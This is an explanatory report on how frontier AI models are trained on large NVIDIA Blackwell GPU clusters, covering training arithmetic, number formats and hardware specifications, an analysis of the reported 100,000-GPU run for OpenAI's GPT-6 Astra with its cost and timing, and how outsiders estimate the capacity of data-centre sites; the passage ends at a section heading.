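# Training frontier AI models on very large clusters of Nvidia Blackwell GPUs

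## How a frontier model is trained and what a Blackwell cluster is

Blackwell is a generation of graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company NVIDIA designs for artificial intelligence. GPUs were originally designed to draw images for computer games, and they do many simple calculations at once. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, link tens of thousands of these processors into one machine and run it for weeks or months to produce a single model. OpenAI's largest run so far, for its model GPT-6 Astra, used more than 100,000 GPUs at the company's Stargate site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

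### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the information in the parameters comes from pretraining. In this stage, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In 2025 NVIDIA described popular open models as having tens to hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of models, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, so processing each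 token uses only 49 billion of those parameters.

Each step of pretraining has three parts. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the network layer by layer to produce predictions. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its own parameters. The software then compares the predictions with the real text and computes the error. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and calculates how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error. In the update, an algorithm called the optimiser moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If a step covers ten million tokens, training on ten trillion tokens takes a million steps, which must run one after another because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. The processors need such fast connections because they all work on the same step and have to combine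 their results before the next one starts.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing software, and a checking program or another model grades the attempts. The model is then updated to make the kind of output that scored well more likely. RL loads the hardware differently from pretraining because the model must first generate its attempts token by token, which can take up much of the machine's time. According to NVIDIA's 2025 account, post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL) used less computation than pretraining for a single model, but the amount was growing fast. OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra mentions both pretraining data and grading during RL, so a GPU count for "training" could in principle refer to either stage.

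### Counting arithmetic

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A tiny layer with parameters 1.5 and 0.5 and inputs 2 and 4 outputs 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition to a running total, so the layer uses 4 FLOP. A forward pass through a full model likewise takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass takes about 4, because each layer needs two products as large as the one in the forward pass, one to find how its own parameters should change and one to pass the error to the layer before it. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, an online textbook chapter, derives the total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token this way, and EleutherAI, a research group, gives the same rule in its guide to training requirements.

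For a mixture of experts, the parameters that count are those a token actually passes through. DeepSeek's larger model therefore needs about 6 × 49 billion, or 294 billion, FLOP for each token of pretraining. (The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.)

FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations performed per second. One petaFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second. A GPU with a peak of 2.5 petaFLOP/s could process at most about 8,500 tokens per second when training the DeepSeek model, but real runs reach only a fraction of peak speed.

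### Number formats

The peak depends on how many bits the hardware uses for each number. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a few digits of precision. BF16, long the standard format for training, uses 16 bits, and FP8 uses 8. With fewer bits, the same silicon can do more operations per second and the same memory can hold more numbers, but each number is less precise.

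NVFP4 is Nvidia's own 4-bit number format. As NVIDIA (2025) explains in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, a 4-bit element can only take the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To represent other numbers, NVFP4 divides a matrix into blocks of 16 numbers and stores an FP8 scale factor for each block, plus one more scale for the whole matrix. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.30 and two others are 0.11 and 0.07. Dividing them by a scale of 0.05 gives 6, 2.2 and 1.4, which round to the permitted values 6, 2 and 1.5. Multiplying by the scale again gives 0.30, 0.10 and 0.075, so the largest number is preserved exactly and the other two are somewhat off. Counting the block's scale factor, each number takes 4.5 bits.

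Errors of that kind can add up over trillions of tokens, and until recently it was unclear whether a model could be trained this way at all. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 model's error on unseen text stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, against the FP8 model's 62.62%, but did a little worse at coding. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a later technical report, describes a larger run in which the developers copied the model at three points, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. It reports an average gap in training error of less than 0.4% between the copies and the main run.

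Neither run was 4-bit throughout. The 12-billion-parameter model kept 16% of its main matrix layers in BF16, left attention and several other components in higher precision, and stored the master copy of its parameters in 32 bits. Some use of higher precision seems necessary for now. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an improved recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model. With every layer in NVFP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens, but with the last 15% of the network in BF16, it remained stable for a trillion tokens. A GPU's peak NVFP4 throughput therefore applies, at best, to most of the arithmetic in such a run, and a calculation that applies it to all the arithmetic will overestimate throughput.

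### From the die to the fleet

The smallest unit of the hardware is the die, a single piece of silicon. A Blackwell GPU contains two dies, each about as large as chip-making machines can print, connected by a link of 10 terabytes per second (TB/s). NVIDIA counts the pair as one GPU, and so does software. NVIDIA combines two GPUs with a Grace processor, which handles general computing, to form what it calls a superchip. This superchip is named GB200, or GB300 if it uses the later Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

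The NVL72 rack is a liquid-cooled cabinet. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide, the GB200 version has 72 GPUs in 18 trays of four, plus nine trays of switches for NVLink, the company's fast network for GPUs. NVLink gives each GPU 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth to the other 71. The guide puts the rack's power use at about 120 kilowatts, while Supermicro, which builds these racks, puts it at 125 to 135 kilowatts. The GPUs account for 86 kilowatts of that if they all run at their 1,200-watt limit. Blackwell Ultra GPUs can draw 1,400 watts each, or 101 kilowatts for all 72.

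Links between racks are much slower than NVLink, which connects the GPUs within a rack. Each GPU in a GB200 rack has a 400-gigabit-per-second link to other racks, and each GPU in a GB300 rack has an 800-gigabit link, according to NVIDIA. NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, which is 18 times the speed of the GB200's outside link (400 gigabits is 50 gigabytes) and 9 times the speed of the GB300's. NVIDIA describes NVLink as 36 times faster than 400-gigabit Ethernet in its documentation, but that figure compares NVLink's total for both directions, 1,800 gigabytes per second, with Ethernet's speed in one direction.

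A cluster is a set of racks on a common network that can work together on one job. NVIDIA's (2025) reference design builds clusters from groups of eight racks, or 576 GPUs, and allows 1.2 megawatts for each group. That is 150 kilowatts per rack, which is more than the rack itself consumes, and planners have to provide for the larger figure. The design extends to 128 racks with 9,216 GPUs "and beyond". A run on 100,000 GPUs needs about 1,390 racks, almost eleven times as many.

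A site is a data centre campus. It may hold several clusters, and some may serve users or run experiments while another trains a model. The fleet is everything a developer owns or rents, at all its sites.

Reports mix these units up. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gives the number in its text as some 100,000 "server racks". That many racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and draw about 12 gigawatts. Confusing superchips with GPUs is an easier mistake to make, since 100,000 GB200 superchips contain only 200,000 GPUs.

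### Peak figures, dense and sparse

NVIDIA (2025) lists a GB200 GPU in its Blackwell datasheet at 5 petaFLOP/s in BF16, 10 in FP8 and 20 in FP4. According to a footnote, these figures are "with sparsity", which means that if two of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zero, the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. Pretraining ordinarily uses full, or dense, matrices, so the relevant ceilings are half as high, at 2.5, 5 and 10 petaFLOP/s. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists the same dense values.

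Halving the sparse figure does not always give the dense one, however. For Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA gives 15 petaFLOP/s dense and 20 sparse in NVFP4. NVIDIA's page for its DGX GB300 system also almost certainly mislabels the rack's FP8 peak. It lists 720 petaFLOP/s "without sparsity", or 10 per GPU, but NVIDIA's own comparison of the chips gives 5 dense and 10 sparse, and its specifications for the GB300 rack mark the same 720 as sparse. Anyone who relied on the DGX label would overstate the rack's dense FP8 peak by a factor of two.

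The table gives dense peaks and the other figures that matter for training, per GPU. The H100, from the Hopper generation, is Blackwell's predecessor.

| Per GPU | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Blackwell Ultra (GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| BF16, dense (petaFLOP/s) | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| FP8, dense (petaFLOP/s) | 1.98 | 5 | 5 |
| NVFP4, dense (petaFLOP/s) | not supported | 10 | 15 |
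| Memory | 80 GB | 192 GB (186 usable) | 288 GB (278 usable) |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| NVLink, both directions together | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| GPUs on one NVLink network | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W |

GB300 is no better than GB200 in BF16 or FP8, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* page also notes. Its gains are in 4-bit arithmetic and memory. Memory matters because a model needs far more of it during training than once it is finished. The parameters, the gradients (the results of the backward pass) and the optimiser's two running averages are commonly all stored as 32-bit numbers, in which case training takes 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters then needs 25.6 terabytes, nearly all the GPU memory of two GB200 racks, not counting the intermediate results that the training software also has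 to store.

### A hundred thousand H100s and a hundred thousand Blackwells

NVIDIA's headline figures for the H100 also assume sparsity, and the dense figures are half as large, according to a footnote in the H100 datasheet. At dense peak rates, one Blackwell GPU equals about 2.5 H100s in BF16 or FP8. Each of Blackwell's basic computing blocks does twice as many operations per clock cycle as Hopper's, and Blackwell has more blocks and a faster clock (NVIDIA, 2024). Moving from FP8 on the H100 to NVFP4 on Blackwell raises the peak per GPU about fivefold with a GB200, or about 7.5-fold with a GB300.

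A cluster of 100,000 H100s thus has a dense BF16 peak of about 99 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s), and a cluster of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs has a peak of 250. The Blackwell cluster also has twice as many dies and more than twice as much memory. Its GPUs can draw 120 megawatts, or 140 if they are Blackwell Ultras, compared with 70 for the H100s.

Measured training times are a better basis for comparing GPUs than peak speeds, which are only upper limits. In the June 2025 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality, 512 Hopper GPUs took 269 minutes to complete a pretraining task with the 405-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1. The same number of Blackwell GPUs in GB200 racks took 121 minutes, making them 2.2 times as fast. At that rate, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would do the work of about 220,000 Hoppers, if the ratio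 holds in clusters two hundred times larger. NVIDIA advertises a fourfold speedup for GB200 racks over H100s, based on a projection for a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters on about 32,800 GPUs. That kind of model has more to gain from having 72 GPUs on one fast network, so the factor of four may be right for it, but the measured 2.2 is safer for converting Hopper GPU counts into Blackwell counts.

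## The number of GPUs in one run: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has given the public one number about the hardware behind GPT-6 Astra. At a press briefing for the launch on 3 September 2026, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, said Astra's training run was larger than any the company had done before. He called it "the first time we've pre-trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" and said the GPUs were at the Stargate site in Texas. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes the remark from the technology news site The New Stack. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also attributes the statement to Clark and specifies pretraining. The summary in Axios mentions only a "training run". All three accounts go back to the same briefing, so their agreement is evidence that OpenAI made the claim but not further evidence that it is true.

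Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the same number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which was published on 4 September but took place before the launch. The interviewer asked whether Astra was "a new pre-train" and whether OpenAI would release details of its size or architecture. Brockman declined to discuss the architecture but called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Clark's statement could mean that OpenAI had already passed 100,000 GPUs at another site, but Brockman's rules that out. It also means that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI trained at the same Texas site earlier in 2026, used 100,000 GPUs or fewer. Brockman didn't say whether Astra had a new pretraining run. Clark's statement implies that it did, although a developer can also continue pretraining an older model instead of starting from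 scratch.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that Astra was "trained on ~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72", with "400K GPUs coming online next". His "~100K+" means something like "about 100,000 or more", which is looser than OpenAI's "more than 100,000". Huang also named the type of chip. At the launch OpenAI had given a count and a place but no GPU model, as Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*, a Vietnamese news report, pointed out. "Grace Blackwell" covers both the GB200 and the later GB300. The GB200 is more likely, because in April OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had described the Texas site as running GB200 systems.

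All of these people have a stake in the claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang was replying to the chief executive of Crusoe, which built the campus in Abilene, Texas, and was raising about $3 billion. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. PC Gamer noted rumours that OpenAI would float on the stock market. No outsider has measured the run. Still, Clark and Brockman were in a position to know, and the number is plausible for a campus of this size. Huang's post is weaker support than it looks, since a supplier knows how many GPUs it has shipped to a site but may know only from the customer how many were used for one job.

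### What "trained on 100,000 GPUs" can mean

The number of GPUs training a model changes over time. A developer may start on part of a cluster and add racks as they become ready, and breakdowns put machines out of service. Suppose a run uses 60,000 GPUs for 60 days and then 110,000 for another 40. Its peak is 110,000 GPUs, but its average over the 100 days is 80,000. Multiplying the peak by the full duration gives 11 million GPU-days, but the run used only 8 million.

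A count may also cover pretraining alone or every stage of training. Counting every stage gives a larger number, because much of RL consists of generating attempts at tasks, which a developer can do on other machines. Clark said that Astra was the first OpenAI release for which earlier models played a significant role in supervising the training, so a count might also include the GPUs that ran those models.

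Clark's statement supports a peak GPU count for pretraining but not an average, because it would be true even if the run passed 100,000 GPUs only in its last week. Neither Huang nor Brockman named a stage of training. Brockman went on to tell Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", work that mostly comes after pretraining. He didn't say how much, and it is hard to tell whether he still meant the same 100,000 GPUs.

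Taken together, the statements suggest that at some point during Astra's pretraining, OpenAI had more than 100,000 GPUs working on it at one campus in Texas. The real number was probably not much higher, since a company that had used 200,000 would have had little reason to say "more than 100,000". Huang's tilde also suggests a number close to 100,000.

### GPUs, not racks

Huang's post has no noun after "NVLink72", and NVL72 is the name of a rack. PC Gamer and Soha both took him to be counting racks. Soha wrote that the figure meant about 100,000 whole systems, not simply individual GPUs.

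The two readings differ by a factor of 72. The Argentine news site Infobae uses a figure of 140 kilowatts per rack. At that rate, 100,000 racks with 7.2 million GPUs would draw 14 gigawatts, while 100,000 GPUs in about 1,389 racks would draw 0.19 gigawatts.

Several facts rule out the larger reading of 7.2 million GPUs. OpenAI itself refers to GPUs. When it announced Stargate in January 2025, it committed to securing 10 gigawatts of infrastructure across the United States by 2029, and the racks alone would need more than that at a single site. Alan D. Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026) reproduces a July 2025 post in which OpenAI expected more than 5 gigawatts of Stargate capacity, most of it not yet built, to run over 2 million chips. Huang's post would also make no sense, because he would hardly present another 400,000 GPUs as the next big step if he had just announced a run on 7.2 million. The Next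 Web compared the two readings the day after the post and concluded that he almost certainly meant GPUs, though NVIDIA had not clarified this by then.

Huang's loose wording also appears in Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two*, which describes each building at the site as hosting up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". That many racks would draw 7 gigawatts per building, but the whole campus is planned for 1.2 gigawatts. The writer must have meant 50,000 GPUs in NVL72 racks, and that is also the natural way to read Huang.

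A smaller error could come from counting dies instead of GPUs. SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA planned to count dies starting with its next generation, Rubin, and to call a rack with 72 GPU packages NVL144. Under that convention, Astra's 100,000 GPUs would be counted as 200,000.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, the company lists dozens of benchmark scores and the price of using the model. It credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but it does not describe the run, and even the GPU count is missing. Neither there nor in the remarks by Clark and Brockman has OpenAI disclosed:

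- how long pretraining took, or the training as a whole;
- which number format the arithmetic used;
- what share of the hardware's peak the run achieved (its utilisation);
- how many tokens the model processed;
- how many parameters it has, and how many of them each token passes through if it is a mixture of experts;
- how much of the computation went into RL.

The unknown length and numerical precision of the run matter more than any remaining doubt about the GPU count. A 120-day run does four times as much arithmetic as a 30-day run on the same machines, and a GB200 GPU's dense peak is four times as high in NVFP4 as in BF16. Together, these unknowns leave a sixteenfold range in how much arithmetic 100,000 GPUs could have done, even before accounting for utilisation. Thompson lists the parameter count, dataset size and total training time as available to institutional clients, but OpenAI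 has published none of them, so any figures he sells can only be estimates.

### The estimate of $500 million to $1 billion

Infobae reported that the run lasted between 90 and 120 days and cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion to operate. The cost estimate is the rounded product of the number of GPUs, the hours they ran and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. At the low end, 100,000 GPUs running for 90 days use 216 million GPU-hours, which cost $540 million at $2.50 each. At the high end, the same GPUs running for 120 days use 288 million GPU-hours, which cost $1.008 billion at $3.50 each.

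Only the GPU count comes from OpenAI. The article states the duration as a fact without a source, and OpenAI has not disclosed how long the run took, so the duration is an assumption. The estimated cost depends heavily on it, since every additional 30 days adds between $180 million and $252 million. The table repeats the calculation with 100,000 GPUs and a wider range of durations.

| Duration | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 | Cost at $3.50 |
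|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 144 million | $360 million | $504 million |
| 90 days | 216 million | $540 million | $756 million |
| 120 days | 288 million | $720 million | $1,008 million |
| 180 days | 432 million | $1,080 million | $1,512 million |

The calculation also assumes that the run used 100,000 GPUs on average, but Clark's statement supports only the claim that it passed that number at some point. The price is uncertain too, because OpenAI uses the Abilene site through Oracle's cloud business and the hourly rate in that contract is not public. The estimate also excludes earlier experiments, staff, and any RL on other machines. The range of $500 million to $1 billion is a sound rough estimate of the cost of renting 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for three or four months. It is not evidence of how long the run lasted, because the calculation assumed a duration of 90 to 120 days.

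### When the run took place

Public dates put some limits on the duration of the run. Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, is April 2026, so OpenAI must have done some of the training in that month or later. The cutoff does not show when the run began, because a developer can start pretraining on older text and add recent text towards the end.

OpenAI had a working model well before the release on 3 September, so the release date is a poor guide to when pretraining finished. According to Thompson, the company announced mathematical results from an internal version of Astra on 1 August. The Information reported the same day that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had demonstrated the model to policymakers in Washington that week. A model this capable had been through pretraining and at least some RL, so pretraining must have ended by late July and may have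 ended weeks earlier. RL continued after that. Thompson reports that OpenAI paused Astra's RL on 14 August and resumed it on 28 August, six days before the release, and a Yicai headline on 19 August mentioned a two-week pause in OpenAI's frontier training. A figure for the length of Astra's training could therefore differ by a month or more from a figure for its pretraining alone.

The start of the run is harder to date. Thompson puts it at about January 2026 but gives no source. He also takes a remark Altman made in March to be about GPT-6. According to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman said that OpenAI was "training right now on the first site in Abilene" what he thought would be the best model in the world, "hopefully by a lot". If he meant Astra, the run had started by 12 March, the date Thompson gives for the remark.

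Altman more probably meant GPT-5.5 than Astra. In Thompson's own chronology, that model, code-named Spud, finished training in March. It came out on 23 April, and six days later OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5.5, its "latest and smartest model yet", at Abilene. Brockman called Spud "a new pre-train" in early April, so GPT-5.5 was not just a further tuning of an older model. That fits Altman's description of one huge computation. Altman did not name the model, and OpenAI could have had early work on Astra running at the same time, but GPT-5.5 alone is enough to explain his remark.

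Construction progress in Abilene is also evidence against a full-scale Astra run in early March. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centres, cites a 22 April post in which Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational there, and concludes that only two of the eight buildings were running. At 140 kilowatts a rack, 200 megawatts supply about 1,430 racks, or 103,000 GPUs. A job on more than 100,000 GPUs would have used almost all of them, leaving no room for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that the next two buildings opened about a month after Oracle's post.

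Astra's run probably did not reach its full size until GPT-5.5 was finished, which was after 12 March if that was the model Altman had in mind. From then to the end of July is about 140 days, and OpenAI spent some of that time on RL and the mathematical work. If it waited for the new buildings to open in late May, it had little more than two months. Infobae's 120 days is therefore close to the longest that pretraining on more than 100,000 GPUs could plausibly have lasted, and the real figure may well be below 90. The run could have started earlier on fewer GPUs, as Thompson's January date would require, but that phase would add fewer GPU-hours per day than the table assumes. At the BlackRock summit, Altman said only that training a model takes "weeks or months". He also said a freak weather event had brought the Abilene site down for a while, so the GPUs may have computed for less time than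 the calendar length of a run there suggests.

### Huang's 400,000 GPUs

Huang's phrase "400K GPUs coming online next" refers to GPUs starting to operate. He did not say when, where or for what purpose, or whether the 400,000 would include GPUs that OpenAI already had. Infobae presented the number as the size of the next training run, which would use all 400,000 GPUs simultaneously and be four times the scale of Astra. PC Gamer more carefully described plans to bring that much hardware online for whatever comes next.

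Huang may instead have been giving the total for the finished Abilene campus, including the GPUs that trained Astra, since eight buildings with up to 50,000 GPUs each make 400,000. Infobae estimated that 5,556 racks at 140 kilowatts each, plus 50% for cooling and other equipment, would need about 1.2 gigawatts, which matches the planned size of the campus. The match does not prove that Huang meant Abilene, because NVIDIA and OpenAI have a supply agreement for 10 gigawatts and the GPUs could go elsewhere.

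OpenAI has not announced a run on 400,000 GPUs. Even if it gets all 400,000, it could use many of them to serve customers or run experiments. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution in further scaling in an essay published on the day of Huang's post, and that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

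## The capacity of a site and the size of a run

OpenAI's campus in Abilene has room for about 400,000 GPUs, roughly four times the number the company gave for Astra's pretraining. A site's capacity limits the size of any run that takes place entirely there, but the run can be much smaller. Some of the planned GPUs may not have arrived, others may be installed but lack power, and many of the working ones may be serving users or running experiments.

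### Announced, installed and operating GPUs

Announced capacity is what a company plans to build, and installed capacity is the hardware already in the racks. Operating capacity is installed hardware that has the power, cooling and network connections to do useful work. News reports often give one number without specifying which of the three it is.

Colossus 2 is a group of data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and neighbouring Southaven, Mississippi. Elon Musk's company xAI began building it, and SpaceX has owned it since acquiring xAI in February 2026. Before any of the site was running, Musk announced that the first batch would be 550,000 GB200 and GB300 GPUs, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts about 110,000 GPUs there in October 2025, a fifth of the number announced. It puts about 220,000 there in April 2026 and 440,000 in June. In late September, Musk reported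 550,000, of which 110,000 were GB200s and 440,000 were GB300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*.

SpaceX's headline measure is installed capacity. Its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing, defines "Nameplate Compute Draw" as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each one can draw, including its share of the server's power. The company adds that this does not represent actual power consumption or utilisation.

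Even careful forecasts of operating capacity can be too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1 gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in February 2026, and that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio would reach it in May. Epoch AI later estimated that Colossus 2 had less than 0.7 gigawatts in April, though it passed 1 gigawatt by June. Prometheus was still below 1 gigawatt in late November.

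### How outsiders estimate capacity

Owners rarely publish a full inventory of a site, so many of the available figures come from researchers who infer them from what they can see. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a process that starts with satellite images. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, and commercial images with 30-centimetre resolution show the individual fans on cooling units. Rows of cooling units, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Drone and thermal images help show whether a building is already running.

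Diesel generators and gas turbines need air-quality permits, and the applications often give the number of machines, their power, the planned buildings and the owner. But plans change, and a site can have more generating capacity than its owner is allowed to use. ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД*, a Russian article on an analysis by the site SemiAccurate, reports 89 gas turbines at Colossus 2. They could generate about 2.5 gigawatts, but environmental rules limit SpaceX to 1.24 gigawatts from its own turbines.

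Cooling equipment is a better clue, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the cooling units have to remove. Epoch AI fitted formulas to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. Multiplying that capacity by the number of units gives the heat the site can shed. Dividing the result by a factor that allows for heat from power supplies and lighting gives the site's IT power, the electrical capacity for its computing equipment. Epoch AI's estimate for seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, was 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit for the site corresponds to almost exactly the same figure.

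The method can go badly wrong if the researchers misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first applied its formula for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 824 megawatts, that range is about 590 to 1,150 megawatts.

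If the number and type of chips are public, Epoch AI can estimate a site's power without using its cooling equipment. It multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to cover the other computing equipment on the site. It trusts this method more but can seldom use it. Usually it has to infer the type of chip from what the owner had bought by the previous quarter, then divide the site's estimated power by the power per chip to get the number of chips. Because that number is calculated from the power estimate, agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

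### Checking the figures for Colossus 2

SpaceX's prospectus gives both GPU counts and power for parts of Colossus 2, so the power per GPU can be checked. The first cluster has about 110,000 GB200 GPUs and 210 megawatts of "compute power", or 1.91 kilowatts per GPU. The second has 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts, or 2.0 kilowatts per GPU. These figures include the rest of the server, so they are higher than the 1.2 and 1.4 kilowatts that the GPUs alone can draw. At 1.91 kilowatts per GPU, a rack of 72 needs about 137 kilowatts, close to the figures that rack builders give.

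The 550,000 GPUs that Musk reported in September need 1,050 to 1,100 megawatts, at 1.9 to 2.0 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed the site at 946 megawatts on 6 November.

The 946 megawatts is the site's IT power in June, when it had about 440,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimated the power of their servers at about 830 megawatts and multiplied by 1.14 to get IT power. The 1.07 gigawatts covers more GPUs but only their servers. The table compares both dates on the same basis.

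| Colossus 2 | GPUs | Server power | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW |
| Late September 2026 | 550,000 | about 1,070 MW | about 1,220 MW |

The real difference is therefore about 270 megawatts of IT power, and 110,000 additional GPUs account for most of it. Epoch AI's later estimates agree with this. AktienCheck's *KI-Rechenleistung* (2026), a report on a German finance site, gives them as 1,119 megawatts for September and 1,246 for October. So the September count of 550,000 GPUs is plausible, but the check is not fully independent because Epoch AI relies on SpaceX's filing and Musk's posts.

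Musk's claims about the months after September fit Epoch AI's figure less well. He said that another 220,000 GB300s would be fully operational within a week, 220,000 more in November and another 220,000 in late December "if we get lucky". The October batch alone would have brought the site to 770,000 GPUs and about 1.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's figure of 1,246 megawatts corresponds to only about 580,000 GPUs.

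Some of the missing GPUs may have been in place but not running. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that SpaceX put its computing capacity at 1.7 gigawatts on 30 September. Based on *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), the older Colossus 1 accounts for about 0.3 gigawatts of that. The 550,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 account for another 1.07. The remaining 0.3 gigawatts or so could power about 150,000 GB300s. SpaceX may have counted racks that were installed but not yet running, though it has not broken the total down.

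According to AktienCheck, three of five buildings at Colossus 2 were operating in early December, and Epoch AI expected the other two to start in February and March 2027. Musk had promised them for November and December. On 6 December he said the site's capacity would roughly double within about 30 days. Capacity had grown by an average of 84 megawatts a month over the previous year, so to double in a month it would have to grow 15 times as fast.

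### Abilene and the Meta and Microsoft sites

Epoch AI also estimates each site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 GPUs that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.53 H100s. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026, and the last column converts them into Blackwell GPUs.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Same peak in Blackwell GPUs |
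|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | about 580,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | about 400,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | about 300,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | about 300,000 |

The figure for Abilene is better supported than most. Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, based on reported capacity, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Subtracting cooling and other overheads leaves about 105 megawatts of IT power per building, or 840 for all eight. An estimate of 824 megawatts therefore implies that the whole campus was operating by November, with about the 400,000 GPUs it was designed for. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion there, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US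 sites stand*, so the site may not grow much further for the company.

The campus was much smaller when OpenAI trained Astra. Four buildings were probably running by late May, which would have given it about 200,000 GPUs. A run on slightly more than 100,000 would have used about half of them, but that is only a quarter of the November total. A run can use only the capacity operating at the time, so a later figure can greatly overstate its maximum size.

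The GPU counts for Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are rougher because they assume that the sites contain only Blackwell GPUs. Meta and Microsoft mainly use NVIDIA GPUs, but an older or newer generation would change the count. Both companies are building much larger sites. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Fairwater Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana will reach 1,632. Those are final capacities, so they can't be used to estimate the largest training run either company could have done in 2026.

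### How owners divide a site

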